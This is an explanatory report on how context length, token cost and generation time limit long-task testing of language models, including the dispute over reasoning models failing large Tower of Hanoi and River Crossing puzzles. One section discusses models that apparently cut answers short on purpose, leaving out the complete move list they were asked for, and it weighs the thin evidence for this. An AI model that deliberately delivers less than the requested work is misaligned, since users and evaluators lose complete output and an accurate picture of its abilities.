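# How context length, cost and generation time limit the testing of language models on long tasks

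## What limits a test made of long tasks

Developers, academic researchers and government institutes test large language models by setting them tasks and scoring the results. An exam question that needs a one-paragraph answer takes a model a few seconds and costs a few cents. A long task, such as solving a puzzle that requires thousands of moves or using hundreds of commands to find and repair a fault in a large program, takes much longer and costs more. Developers now sell models for this kind of work. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, advertises the company's most capable generally available model for days of work on ambiguous problems.

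A test made of long tasks has to fit within the amount of text a model can handle, and running it takes money and time. These limits determine how large the problems are, how many there are and how many times the model attempts each one. They also make failures harder to interpret, since a model may fail because it cannot do the task or because the test stopped too early.

### How a transcript grows

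Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. A model generates its response one token at a time, computing each token from all the text so far. Providers charge for the tokens a model reads (input) and charge more for each token it writes (output). Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and those tokens also count as output.

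A model carries nothing over from one request to the next, so continuing earlier work means sending the earlier text again. This matters most when the model runs as an agent, as it does in most long tests. The scaffold, the software around the model, sends it the task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a file editor. The model replies with a tool call. The scaffold carries out the call, adds the result to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back for the next turn. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) compares this to a snowball, because the agent rereads the original prompt and every response so far before each new action.

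A model's context window limits how long the transcript can grow. The window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at one time, and for Fable 5.2 it is one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, everything in the request counts towards this limit, including tool definitions, tool results and images, and so does the response. On recent Claude models, the reasoning from earlier turns also stays in the transcript, so the customer pays for it once as output and again as input on every later turn.

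A separate output limit applies to the number of tokens in a single response, including reasoning. For Fable 5.2, it is 128,000. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, the sum of its maximum input (922,000) and its output limit (128,000).

The form of the test determines which of these limits ends a run, meaning one attempt by a model at one task. If a model must give its whole solution in one response, it usually reaches the output limit first. For example, a model that must list every move of a long puzzle stops partway through the list. An agent that reaches the output limit loses only the rest of that response, and the scaffold can prompt it to continue. An agent's run ends when the context window is full. If the transcript alone is too long for the window, Anthropic's interface returns an error. If the transcript fits but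 the response fills the remaining space, generation stops, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises developers to treat the response as truncated.

### The bill for rereading

An agent can run up a large bill long before it fills its window. Take one that adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript each turn, about 1,500 words of reasoning, commands and tool results, and works for 200 turns. The final transcript is 400,000 tokens long, well inside Fable 5.2's window. But the model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second, and 400,000 on the last. The total input is

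2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 2,000 × 200 × 201 / 2 = 40.2 million tokens.

The total number of tokens processed grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so an agent that works for 400 turns processes 160.4 million tokens, about four times as many as one that works for 200.

*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists standard prices for Fable 5.2 of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The 40.2 million input tokens therefore cost $321.60. If the model wrote 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each turn, its 100,000 output tokens would add only $4.

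Prompt caching removes most of this cost. The computation for each token depends only on the tokens before it, so if the next request begins with the same text, the provider can reuse the stored computation and process only the new text at the end. Fable 5.2 customers pay $10 per million tokens to write text into a cache that lasts five minutes, and $0.20 per million to read it back. In the example, each of the 400,000 tokens is written to the cache once, and the other 39.8 million are cache reads.

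| Item | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Input at the standard price | $321.60 | – |
| Cache writes (0.4 million tokens) | – | $4.00 |
| Cache reads (39.8 million tokens) | – | $7.96 |
| Output (0.1 million tokens) | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Total | $325.60 | $15.96 |

Caching cuts the cost by a factor of twenty, but half of the remaining cost is for rereading. Cached tokens still take up as much of the context window as any others.

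How much an evaluator saves with caching depends on the set-up and the provider's prices. If a tool takes longer than five minutes, as a slow software test suite might, the cache expires, and writing a 300,000-token transcript into it again costs another $3. Fable 5.2's one-hour cache, at $16 per million tokens written, avoids that for an extra $2.40 over the whole run. If the scaffold changes an early part of the transcript, the cache is lost from that point on. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens for cached input, and doubles its input and cache rates once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. At those rates, input for the same 200-turn run would cost about $68 with caching and $618 without.

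Anthropic also halves its prices for customers who submit requests in batches and wait for the results. The discount suits a test in which each task needs one response, but an agent would have to wait for a batch at each of its 200 turns.

### The wait for the output

Long outputs are slow because a model writes one token at a time. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, 64,000 output tokens take about 11 minutes and 10 million take about 28 hours. That speed is somewhat generous for the most capable models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page from a firm that tests models independently, lists the predecessor of Fable 5.2 at 62.2 tokens a second, so 10 million tokens would take almost 45 hours. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 is up to 30 percent faster than that predecessor. It also sells a fast mode with up to 2.5 times the speed at double the price, which would raise the cost of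 10 million output tokens from $400 to $800.

Adding machines shortens a test with many tasks, because the tasks can run in parallel, but it does not shorten a single serial run. The model cannot compute a token until it has the previous one, and an agent cannot choose its next command until it has the result of the last. A hundred 28-hour runs can all finish within 28 hours if the provider accepts that many requests at once, but adding machines cannot make any of them finish sooner. Dividing a task among several copies of the model helps only where the parts do not depend on each other.

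Tools also take time, sometimes more than the model does. The agent in the example needs about 17 minutes to write its 100,000 tokens. If each of its 200 commands runs for 30 seconds, the commands add 100 minutes.

### Limits that the evaluator sets

An agent with no prospect of finishing can keep issuing commands until its context window is full, so evaluators set their own limits. *Setting Limits*, a guide to the evaluation software Inspect from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the usual ones. A token budget limits the total tokens the model may use on one attempt at a task. A turn cap limits how many times the scaffold may call the model, and a cost limit sets a maximum spend in dollars. A time limit applies to total elapsed time, so it can end a run that spent much of its time waiting for an overloaded provider. Inspect therefore also offers a limit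 on working time, which excludes most such waiting.

The table applies limits of this kind to the agent that adds 2,000 tokens a turn, including 500 of its own output. All the settings except the context window are UK AISI's illustrative values, with the token budget rounded to 500,000.

| Limit | Turn at which the run ends | Transcript at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit of $2, no caching | 15 | 30,000 tokens |
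| Token budget of 500,000, all tokens | 22 | 44,000 tokens |
| Cost limit of $2, with caching | 42 | 84,000 tokens |
| Token budget of 500,000, output plus a tenth of input | 68 | 136,000 tokens |
| Time limit of 15 minutes, at 100 tokens a second | 180 at the latest | 360,000 tokens |
| Turn cap of 300 | 300 | 600,000 tokens |
| Context window of 1 million | 500 | 1 million tokens |

By default, Inspect counts tokens again each time the model rereads them, so a budget of 500,000 tokens ends the run at turn 22 of a task whose full transcript would be 400,000 tokens long. If the same budget counted only output, it would last 1,000 turns, and the agent would fill its context window before then. Two evaluators who both report a budget of 500,000 tokens may therefore have allowed their models very different numbers of turns.

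Inspect still scores a run that reaches a limit, and UK AISI notes that the score is nearly always "incorrect". In the final percentage, a cut-off run looks the same as one that finished with a wrong answer. Inspect's logs record how many turns a run took and how much of its token budget it used, so an evaluator can tell the two apart and report them separately.

### What agents use in practice

With real agents, both the number of tokens added each turn and the number of turns vary. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured both effects together. They ran eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from public code repositories, each with tests that check the fix. Each model used the same scaffold, OpenHands, and attempted every task four times, for a total of 16,000 runs.

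The agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as models use in two shorter kinds of coding work. In the detailed figures, the ratio is 1,200 for code chat, a conversation about a programming problem, and 3,500 for code reasoning, in which the model answers a single question without tools. Input accounted for most of the cost even with caching. Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were the largest item for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every stage, in both tokens and dollars. They describe the growth of input as exponential, but it is quadratic when each turn adds a steady amount, as in the example above. Turns became expensive when the agent brought in new material, for instance by opening a file or running tests.

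Runs by the same agent on the same task differed by up to 30-fold in total tokens. Averaged over the tasks, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and the gap was wider on tasks that used many tokens. Token use was also hard to predict. Jiaxin Pei, one of the co-authors, said in Smith's article that "you only see the token costs after everything is done". Human judgements of difficulty predicted token use only weakly. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a programmer less than 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average task in the group rated at over an hour. The models' predictions of their own token use correlated with the real figures at 0.39 at best and were consistently too low.

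An evaluator who must set a token cap in advance is therefore partly guessing. A cap close to average use cuts off demanding tasks and unlucky runs. It also leaves some models less room than others, since Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 on the same tasks. The eight models all date from 2025, and the exact ratios may well differ for newer ones, but the rereading that causes them follows from how agents work.

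In the same data, Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each task by cost and found that accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs contained many repeated views and edits of the same files. But a run that goes badly tends to become long as a result, so we cannot infer from this comparison that long runs waste money, or how a higher or lower cap would have changed the score.

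### Context compaction

When the transcript nears the limit of the context window, the scaffold or the provider's server can replace the older part with a summary so that the agent can continue. This is called context compaction. The 10 million output tokens in the 28-hour example would fill Fable 5.2's window ten times, so a run of that length needs compaction or another way to discard old text, such as deleting the results of early tool calls.

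Compaction also lowers the cost of a run. Suppose the agent from the example works for 400 turns, and after turn 200 the scaffold replaces its 400,000-token transcript with a 20,000-token summary. The second 200 turns process 44.2 million input tokens, of which 40.2 million are for material added after the summary and 4 million are for rereading the summary. The whole run takes about 85 million tokens, including the request that produces the summary, compared with 160.4 million without compaction. If the scaffold compacts at regular intervals, total input grows in proportion to the number of turns rather than its square.

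Compaction frees up context by replacing earlier parts of the transcript with a summary, but the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out. It may have to look up a file name again or repeat an experiment that already failed. Keeping the full transcript has a drawback too, because accuracy tends to fall as the transcript gets longer. With compaction, a run can continue past the context window until the agent decides to stop or reaches a limit set by the evaluator.

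### Choices for the test designer

The cost of a test is roughly the number of tasks, times the number of runs per task, times the cost of one run. Running a hundred tasks like the one in the example four times each costs $6,384 per model with caching and $130,240 without. A designer who cannot afford that can make the tasks smaller, use fewer of them, repeat each one less often or lower the cap on each run.

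Shortening the tasks saves the most money. Halving their length from 200 turns to 100 cuts the price of a run from $15.96 to $5.98, because the model rereads about a quarter as much text, but the test then leaves out the longer tasks where the model might have failed. Halving the number of tasks only halves the bill, and the score depends more on which tasks are in the set. Halving the number of runs saves just as much, but with one run per task, a designer can't tell a model that always solves a task from one that solves it half the time.

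A lower cap does not affect quick successes. It saves tokens by cutting off long runs, many of which would have failed anyway, since the eight models in the study by Bai and colleagues generally used more tokens on tasks they all failed than on tasks they all solved. It also turns some slow successes into failures, and the designer cannot know how many without letting the runs continue. A designer who is short of time has fewer options. Using fewer tasks or repeats does not shorten the longest run, so the designer has to make the problems smaller or cut the runs off earlier.

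## Whether failure on large puzzles shows a limit of the model or of the test

Test designers can make a puzzle harder by enlarging it, but the larger puzzle usually has a longer solution. A model may then fail only because it has no room to write the solution down. In June 2025, researchers disagreed about whether this had happened on a set of four puzzles. Later researchers designed experiments based on their arguments. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that dispute, but the same question comes up whenever a larger problem needs a longer answer.

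In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which reason before they answer. Accuracy fell to zero on each puzzle once the puzzle passed a certain size, and the researchers concluded that these models have fundamental limitations. Opus and Lawsen (2025) replied the same month, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the zero scores came mainly from the design of the test.

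### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from the first of three pegs to the third. The player can move only one disk at a time and can't place a disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player moves the N − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

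In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for larger numbers of pairs.

The other two puzzles are Checker Jumping and Blocks World. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue pieces on a line have to change sides in (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones. The researchers can change the size of puzzles like these without changing the rules, and a short program that simulates the moves can check every step of a solution.

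Most of the experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, chosen because they show their reasoning, and a version of each that answers without reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues also used OpenAI's o3-mini in experiments where only the final answer mattered. They collected 25 responses from each model at each puzzle size and limited the Claude and DeepSeek models to 64,000 tokens per response, including reasoning. A response had to list every move, and a single illegal move made it a failure, although the solution did not have to be the shortest one. The researchers also told the model in the prompt to write out the complete move list for any solution it considered while reasoning.

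### The case that the models failed

Shojaee and colleagues describe three regimes of difficulty. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues also compared the two kinds at equal total token use by their pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Even with the extra attempts this gave the ordinary models, both kinds failed on the large puzzles.

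On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at about eight disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost every time with reasoning turned on, but its accuracy was close to zero from eight disks upwards. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2 percent of its attempts at eight disks and none at nine.

The models did not seem to be short of space for reasoning. They wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which accuracy collapsed, while still well below the limit. If space had been the problem, we would expect them to have used all of it.

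Shojaee and colleagues also added a step-by-step algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle size as without the algorithm. The researchers had expected an improvement, since finding a solution should take much more work than following instructions.

The position of the first wrong move is further evidence of this. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 50 of 255, and with ten disks around move 100 of 1,023. Models sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. This is odd because the shortest 12-disk solution starts with the entire ten-disk solution. The player has to move the top ten disks to the third peg before moving the eleventh, so a model that follows this solution faces the same early moves in both puzzles.

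River Crossing gives the best evidence that a shortage of space does not explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, for which a solution takes only 11 crossings, and its first illegal move came as early as the fourth. A list of 11 crossings takes a few hundred tokens at most. Even a complete search would fit within the token limit, since six people and a boat can be in at most 2^7 = 128 arrangements. The model also misapplied the rule long before length could matter. In one response for two pairs, which Shojaee and colleagues reproduce, it rejected several legal crossings as violations and then missed an actual violation in its final answer.

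### A reply that began as a joke

The first author of the reply, "C. Opus", is Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Alex Lawsen, the human author, worked at Open Philanthropy, a funding organisation. The trade publication RCR Wireless first attributed the reply to Anthropic in *Anthropic fires back* and later corrected the article. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen's explanation that he had meant the paper as obvious satire. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Gary Marcus dismissed the reply as an error-ridden joke. Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University and has criticised neural networks since the 1990s.

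The paper contains errors, but its main arguments do not depend on who wrote them or why. Those arguments are that the move lists were too long for the output limit, that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, that models deliberately cut their answers short, and that the same models did well when prompted to write a program.

### How many tokens a move list needs

Shojaee and colleagues asked for each Tower of Hanoi move as three numbers in brackets: the disk, the peg it starts from and the peg it goes to. Each move takes about ten tokens, including commas, spaces and brackets, so a complete list of moves for N disks takes about 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens. The table compares this with the limit of 64,000 tokens and gives the time needed to write the list once, at the 100 tokens a second assumed earlier.

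| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Share of the 64,000-token limit | Time to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | 26 seconds |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | 1.7 minutes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | 7 minutes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% | 14 minutes |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% | 55 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 | 16,384% | 29 hours |

Under this limit, no model could have passed with 13 or more disks, however well it understood the puzzle, so we can't learn anything about a model from a score of zero there. The same is true for o3-mini from 14 disks, since it had 100,000 tokens according to Opus and Lawsen. But with eight disks, a model could have written the whole list 25 times, so the limit alone cannot explain why models failed there.

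In practice models run out of space before 13 disks, because their reasoning uses up part of the limit. A model that follows the prompt exactly writes the list of moves at least twice, once while reasoning and once as its answer. Two lists for 12 disks take 81,900 tokens, so at most 11 disks fit. A careful model would also track the position of the disks as it reasons. If it spent 60 tokens per move on noting the move and the new position, and another ten per move in the answer, ten disks would take 71,610 tokens, which is over the limit. Nine disks would take 35,770 tokens, and eight would take 17,850, little more than a quarter of the limit.

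The first version of the reply put the limit much closer to the observed collapse. Opus and Lawsen assumed that a model has to print the full sequence of moves again at every step, so the number of tokens for N disks grows with the square of the number of moves, as 5 × (2^N − 1)². This gave a maximum of seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. But the prompt does not ask for the list again at every step. If it did, eight disks would take 325,125 tokens, five times the limit, and DeepSeek-R1 could not have solved the eight-disk puzzles that it did solve. The formula also contradicts their maximum, because seven disks would take 80,645 tokens, which is already over the limit.

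In a revision of 16 June 2025, Opus and Lawsen replaced this estimate with ten tokens per move. That puts the limit at 12 disks for the Claude and DeepSeek models and 13 for o3-mini, and they concede that the collapse comes well before it. Marcus had already objected in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that the 255 moves needed for eight disks are well within the limit. He also granted that some models could not have written out the solutions to the larger puzzles, and that the Apple researchers should have addressed this.

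Reasoning models run out of output tokens on the largest puzzles, but the collapse starts at much smaller sizes. The idea that the models ran out of space spread anyway. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), for example, wrote on his blog that the puzzles could be made harder until even reasoning models run out of output tokens.

### Puzzles with no solution

The objection to River Crossing is correct. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, and the first version of the Apple paper counted every such puzzle as a failure of the model.

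A short argument shows why. Suppose there are agents on both banks. Every actor is then in the presence of some agent, so every actor's own agent has to be there too, and each bank holds only complete pairs. This restricts how the group can cross:

1. At the start all the agents are on the near bank. The first ones to stay on the far bank have to arrive together and join their actors there, so at most three complete pairs can be on the far bank after that trip.
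2. One pair has to bring the boat back, which leaves at most two.
3. Another pair can now cross, but a pair has to return each time, so nothing is gained.
4. The group can only make progress if all the agents still on the near bank cross in one trip and leave their actors to follow later. The boat has room for three.

At most 2 + 3 = 5 pairs can therefore cross. With six pairs, four agents would have to fit into three seats. A boat for four removes the problem because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, so each round trip moves one more pair across. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that a boat for four or more can take any number of pairs across, and a smaller boat with k seats can take up to 2k − 1.

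Opus and Lawsen write that models received zeros for correctly recognising that a puzzle had no solution. They quote no response in which a model did this, so we do not know how often it happened. The mistake affects only puzzles with six or more pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three, so leaving out the impossible puzzles does not change that result.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only solvable puzzles and gave the model ten attempts at each. Gemini had little trouble when the boat held two or four people, even with 100 pairs. It struggled with four pairs and a boat for three, and most of all with five pairs. Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error, but the differences between these results are large. So the failure with three pairs was a weakness of the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested, and other reasoning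 models of the same year did not have it.

### Answers that a model cuts short

A model can also end its answer before it reaches any limit. Opus and Lawsen quote a response to a Tower of Hanoi puzzle: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." They argue that the model had worked out the solution and chose not to write out every move. A scoring program that checks only the list of moves gives this response a zero, the same score it gives when a model loses track of the disks.

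This would also explain why models wrote less reasoning on the largest puzzles. If a model predicts that working through a thousand moves will take too long, it may instead state the general method and perhaps add a hasty list of moves. Wrong moves would then appear early, as Shojaee and colleagues observed. They interpret the decline in reasoning as a limit on how far these models can scale up their effort, but their token counts fit either explanation.

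The evidence for deliberate stopping is thin, though. The quotation comes from a user of the social network X who had repeated the experiment, and one response is not enough to show how often models stopped this way or at what sizes. Shojaee and colleagues state that they kept only responses that listed the moves in the requested format. This filter should remove open refusals, but it would not remove a complete list that the model wrote carelessly. The filter may also have changed the number of responses, since DeepSeek-R1's score of 18.2 percent at eight disks is not possible with 25 responses.

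If a model fails because the answer is long, requesting fewer moves at a time should help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves per request, but it still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks.

How much the distinction matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If someone needs the complete list, a model that declines to write it is no more useful than one that gets it wrong. But Shojaee and colleagues drew a conclusion about what models can do, and to support it they would have to show that the models had tried to write the list.

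### Asking for a program instead of a move list

Opus and Lawsen also asked for the answer in a different form, as a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. They report very high accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, with each response under 5,000 tokens. A full list of the moves would have taken about 328,000 tokens. In their view, this shows that the models' reasoning was intact and that only the answer format had caused the earlier failures.

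They give no accuracy figures, and they explain in a footnote that they could not afford enough trials for a reliable statistical sample. However, a hundred responses of 5,000 tokens each cost only $20 at Claude Fable 5.2's output price. The result is still plausible, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and its solution is a few lines long.

Writing a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi shows less about a model than Opus and Lawsen suggest. The model may have seen the program many times in training and can reproduce it from memory. The task also doesn't get harder with more disks, because the program for 15 disks is the program for three with one number changed. Success at 15 therefore doesn't show how well a model copes with a larger puzzle. A correct program shows that a model knows the method, but Shojaee and colleagues had tested whether it can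 carry out the method for hundreds of moves without a mistake.

Marcus compares the request for a program to a mathematics exam, where software could solve the integrals instantly but the teacher wants to find out whether the student understands integration. The comparison is less apt than it looks, because a student who writes down a general method that works for every exam question has shown a good deal of understanding, arguably more than one who works through a thousand nearly identical steps. Marcus's stronger point is that models may retrieve the code without understanding it, in which case they would be unable to solve a new puzzle. Asking models for programs that solve unfamiliar puzzles would be a fair test of this, but neither side ran one.

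The program results help explain why supplying the algorithm made no difference. If the models could already write the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, Shojaee and colleagues told them nothing new by putting it in the prompt, and the models still had just as many steps to carry out. Both findings suggest that these models knew the method but failed to execute it, either because they made mistakes or because they did not attempt all of it.

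Shojaee and colleagues report the same lack of improvement on Checker Jumping, but the algorithm they supplied there is a search procedure. The model has to try the possible moves one after another and go back whenever it gets stuck, carrying out the whole search itself. The result therefore does not show that the model failed to follow a simple set of steps.

An evaluator can ask for a program or a list of moves, depending on the claim the test is meant to support. A program makes sense if the model will work as an agent that can write and run code, since a person who had to produce 32,767 moves would write one too. A move list better tests whether a model can keep track of a changing situation over many steps without help.

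### Why the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty

Shojaee and colleagues describe how demanding a puzzle is by the number of moves in its solution, which they call compositional depth. Within one kind of puzzle, accuracy fell as this number rose. The relationship did not hold between different kinds, as the following cases show. The number of crossings for 5 and 100 pairs comes from a solution worked out by hand.

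| Puzzle | Moves in a solution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 5 disks | 31 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always succeeded |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of attempts |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs, boat for 2 | 11 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed; Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble |
| River Crossing, 5 pairs, boat for 3 | 11 | Hardest River Crossing puzzle for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
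| River Crossing, 100 pairs, boat for 4 | 197 | Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded reliably |

The puzzle with 100 pairs is long but repetitive. Two pairs cross and one pair returns, 98 times, and then the last two pairs cross. A model that has found this pattern has no more decisions to make. The Tower of Hanoi is similar for anyone who knows the method. The smallest disk moves on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns in between only one legal move leaves it in place. The puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three has no such pattern. The solver has to find a sequence in which actors, agents and complete pairs cross at the right moments, and most alternatives lead to a violation or back to an earlier position.

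Opus and Lawsen make this argument with a table that compares puzzles by solution length, the number of options at each step, and whether they require search. The table lists one option per step for the Tower of Hanoi, but the rules usually allow three, and there is only one for someone who follows the known method. They also label River Crossing as NP-hard, which means it is believed to have no efficient general solution. The label does not fit this version of the puzzle, because a simple rule determines which instances can be solved, and the solution for larger boats is a repeated pattern. Their broader point still holds despite these mistakes.

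Shojaee and colleagues offer a different explanation in their appendix. They say that the search space for an 11-move River Crossing solution is far smaller than for a 255-move Tower of Hanoi solution, so a need to search should have made the Tower of Hanoi harder. River Crossing does have fewer positions, with at most 128 arrangements of three pairs and a boat, compared with 6,561 arrangements of eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. But a solver who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi doesn't need to search, so the number of positions hardly matters.

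They suspect instead that the models' training data contained few River Crossing solutions for more than two pairs. This is possible but hard to check. The three-pair puzzle is centuries old, and solutions are easy to find online under its usual names, "jealous husbands" and "missionaries and cannibals". The version with actors and agents is less common, and a model might not recognize it as the same puzzle.

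Even within a single type of puzzle, a larger version can have a shorter solution. In the Apple design, the step from three pairs to four, which was meant to make the puzzle harder, also enlarges the boat from two seats to three. Four pairs can then cross in nine trips, while three pairs need eleven with the smaller boat.

The number of moves is still useful to a test designer because it determines how many tokens the answer takes, and so whether it fits the output limit. To judge a puzzle's difficulty, the designer also has to know how many options the solver has at each step, whether a known method removes the need to choose between them, and how likely the model is to have encountered the puzzle before.

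### What changed after the criticism

In the current version of the Apple paper, Shojaee and colleagues limit the Tower of Hanoi to 12 disks and River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. This removes the puzzles that no model could have passed, including the unsolvable ones. They reasonably keep their main conclusion, because the collapse on both puzzles began at smaller sizes. The 12-disk limit does not fully solve the length problem, because a model that writes its list of moves twice, as instructed, still runs out of space at that size.

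Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether models fail because they choose tokens randomly. A model normally picks each token at random from the likely ones, and even a small chance of error at each move adds up over hundreds of moves. When DeepSeek-R1 was set to always pick the most likely token, it still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle sizes, and it did slightly worse on the Tower of Hanoi, with no successes at eight disks. This rules out random picks as the main cause for that model. The move a model rates most likely can still be wrong, however, and the chance of at least one such mistake also grows with the number of moves.

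Other researchers changed their tests to avoid the disputed cases. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (October 2025) uses only the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size, and stops at eight disks. It also repeats the claim that the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves, which Lawsen had withdrawn four months earlier. At ten tokens per move, a model with 64,000 tokens can write the list of moves twice for up to 11 disks. That puzzle takes 2,047 moves, eight times as many as the eight-disk puzzle.

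## The case for raising the budget until scores stop rising

The models in the puzzle dispute had to fit their answer into a single response, but an agent can keep working for as long as the evaluator lets it, so its score depends on the token budget. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from July 2026, argues that if a larger budget would still raise a model's score, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. On this view, to measure a model's ability, an evaluator has to keep raising the budget until the score stops rising.

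UK AISI came to this view by testing models' computer security skills. In March 2026 it published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* with Irregular, a company that runs similar tests. UK AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8 percent of UK AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Earlier models had mostly got stuck long before that, so a larger budget made their failed runs longer. Models released since November 2025 could use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow.

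The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain takes more tokens than the last. If a doubling adds three percentage points, going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million adds 13 points, and the next 13 points take a budget of one billion. Single runs were still cheap at 50 million tokens, costing about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model.

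### Success curves and plateaus

UK AISI wants evaluators to report a success curve, the share of tasks solved plotted against the tokens spent. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the institute, give an exact definition. For every run, they record how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The score at a budget of t tokens is then

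S(t) = (runs with a correct answer within t tokens) / (all runs).

One set of long runs also gives the score at every smaller budget. Suppose a model attempts a task five times. It finds the answer after 0.4 million tokens in one run, 1.5 million in another and 6 million in a third, and fails in the other two. Its score is 20 percent at a budget of one million tokens, 40 percent at five million and 60 percent at ten million.

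However, the smaller budgets are only simulated. A model told it had one million tokens might work faster or submit a rough answer earlier. The curve also can never fall, because a correct answer still counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one.

To decide whether a curve has reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling before the token cap:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

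Here g is the rate of improvement in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat the curve as flat if g is below 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve is flat only if the last doubling adds less than about 0.3 points. This test is strict for a small benchmark, because with 12 problems and ten runs on each, one late success adds 0.8 points and the curve counts as still rising. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than the label "flat" or "rising".

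### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) on five benchmarks. All six models came out between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers added existing data from two of UK AISI's security tests, one covering ten models and the other five. Both sets of security data include Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

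| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Complete jobs at a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Change the code of real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions from many subjects | 100 | 5 million |
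| HealthBench (hard subset) | Respond to medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Solve self-contained security exercises | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Work through one security exercise of 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

These caps include reread tokens, so they allow less work than they appear to. The scaffold compacted the transcript whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. Under those rules, the agent from the first section, which adds 2,000 tokens a turn, would use up 10 million tokens in roughly 150 turns, assuming summaries of 20,000 tokens.

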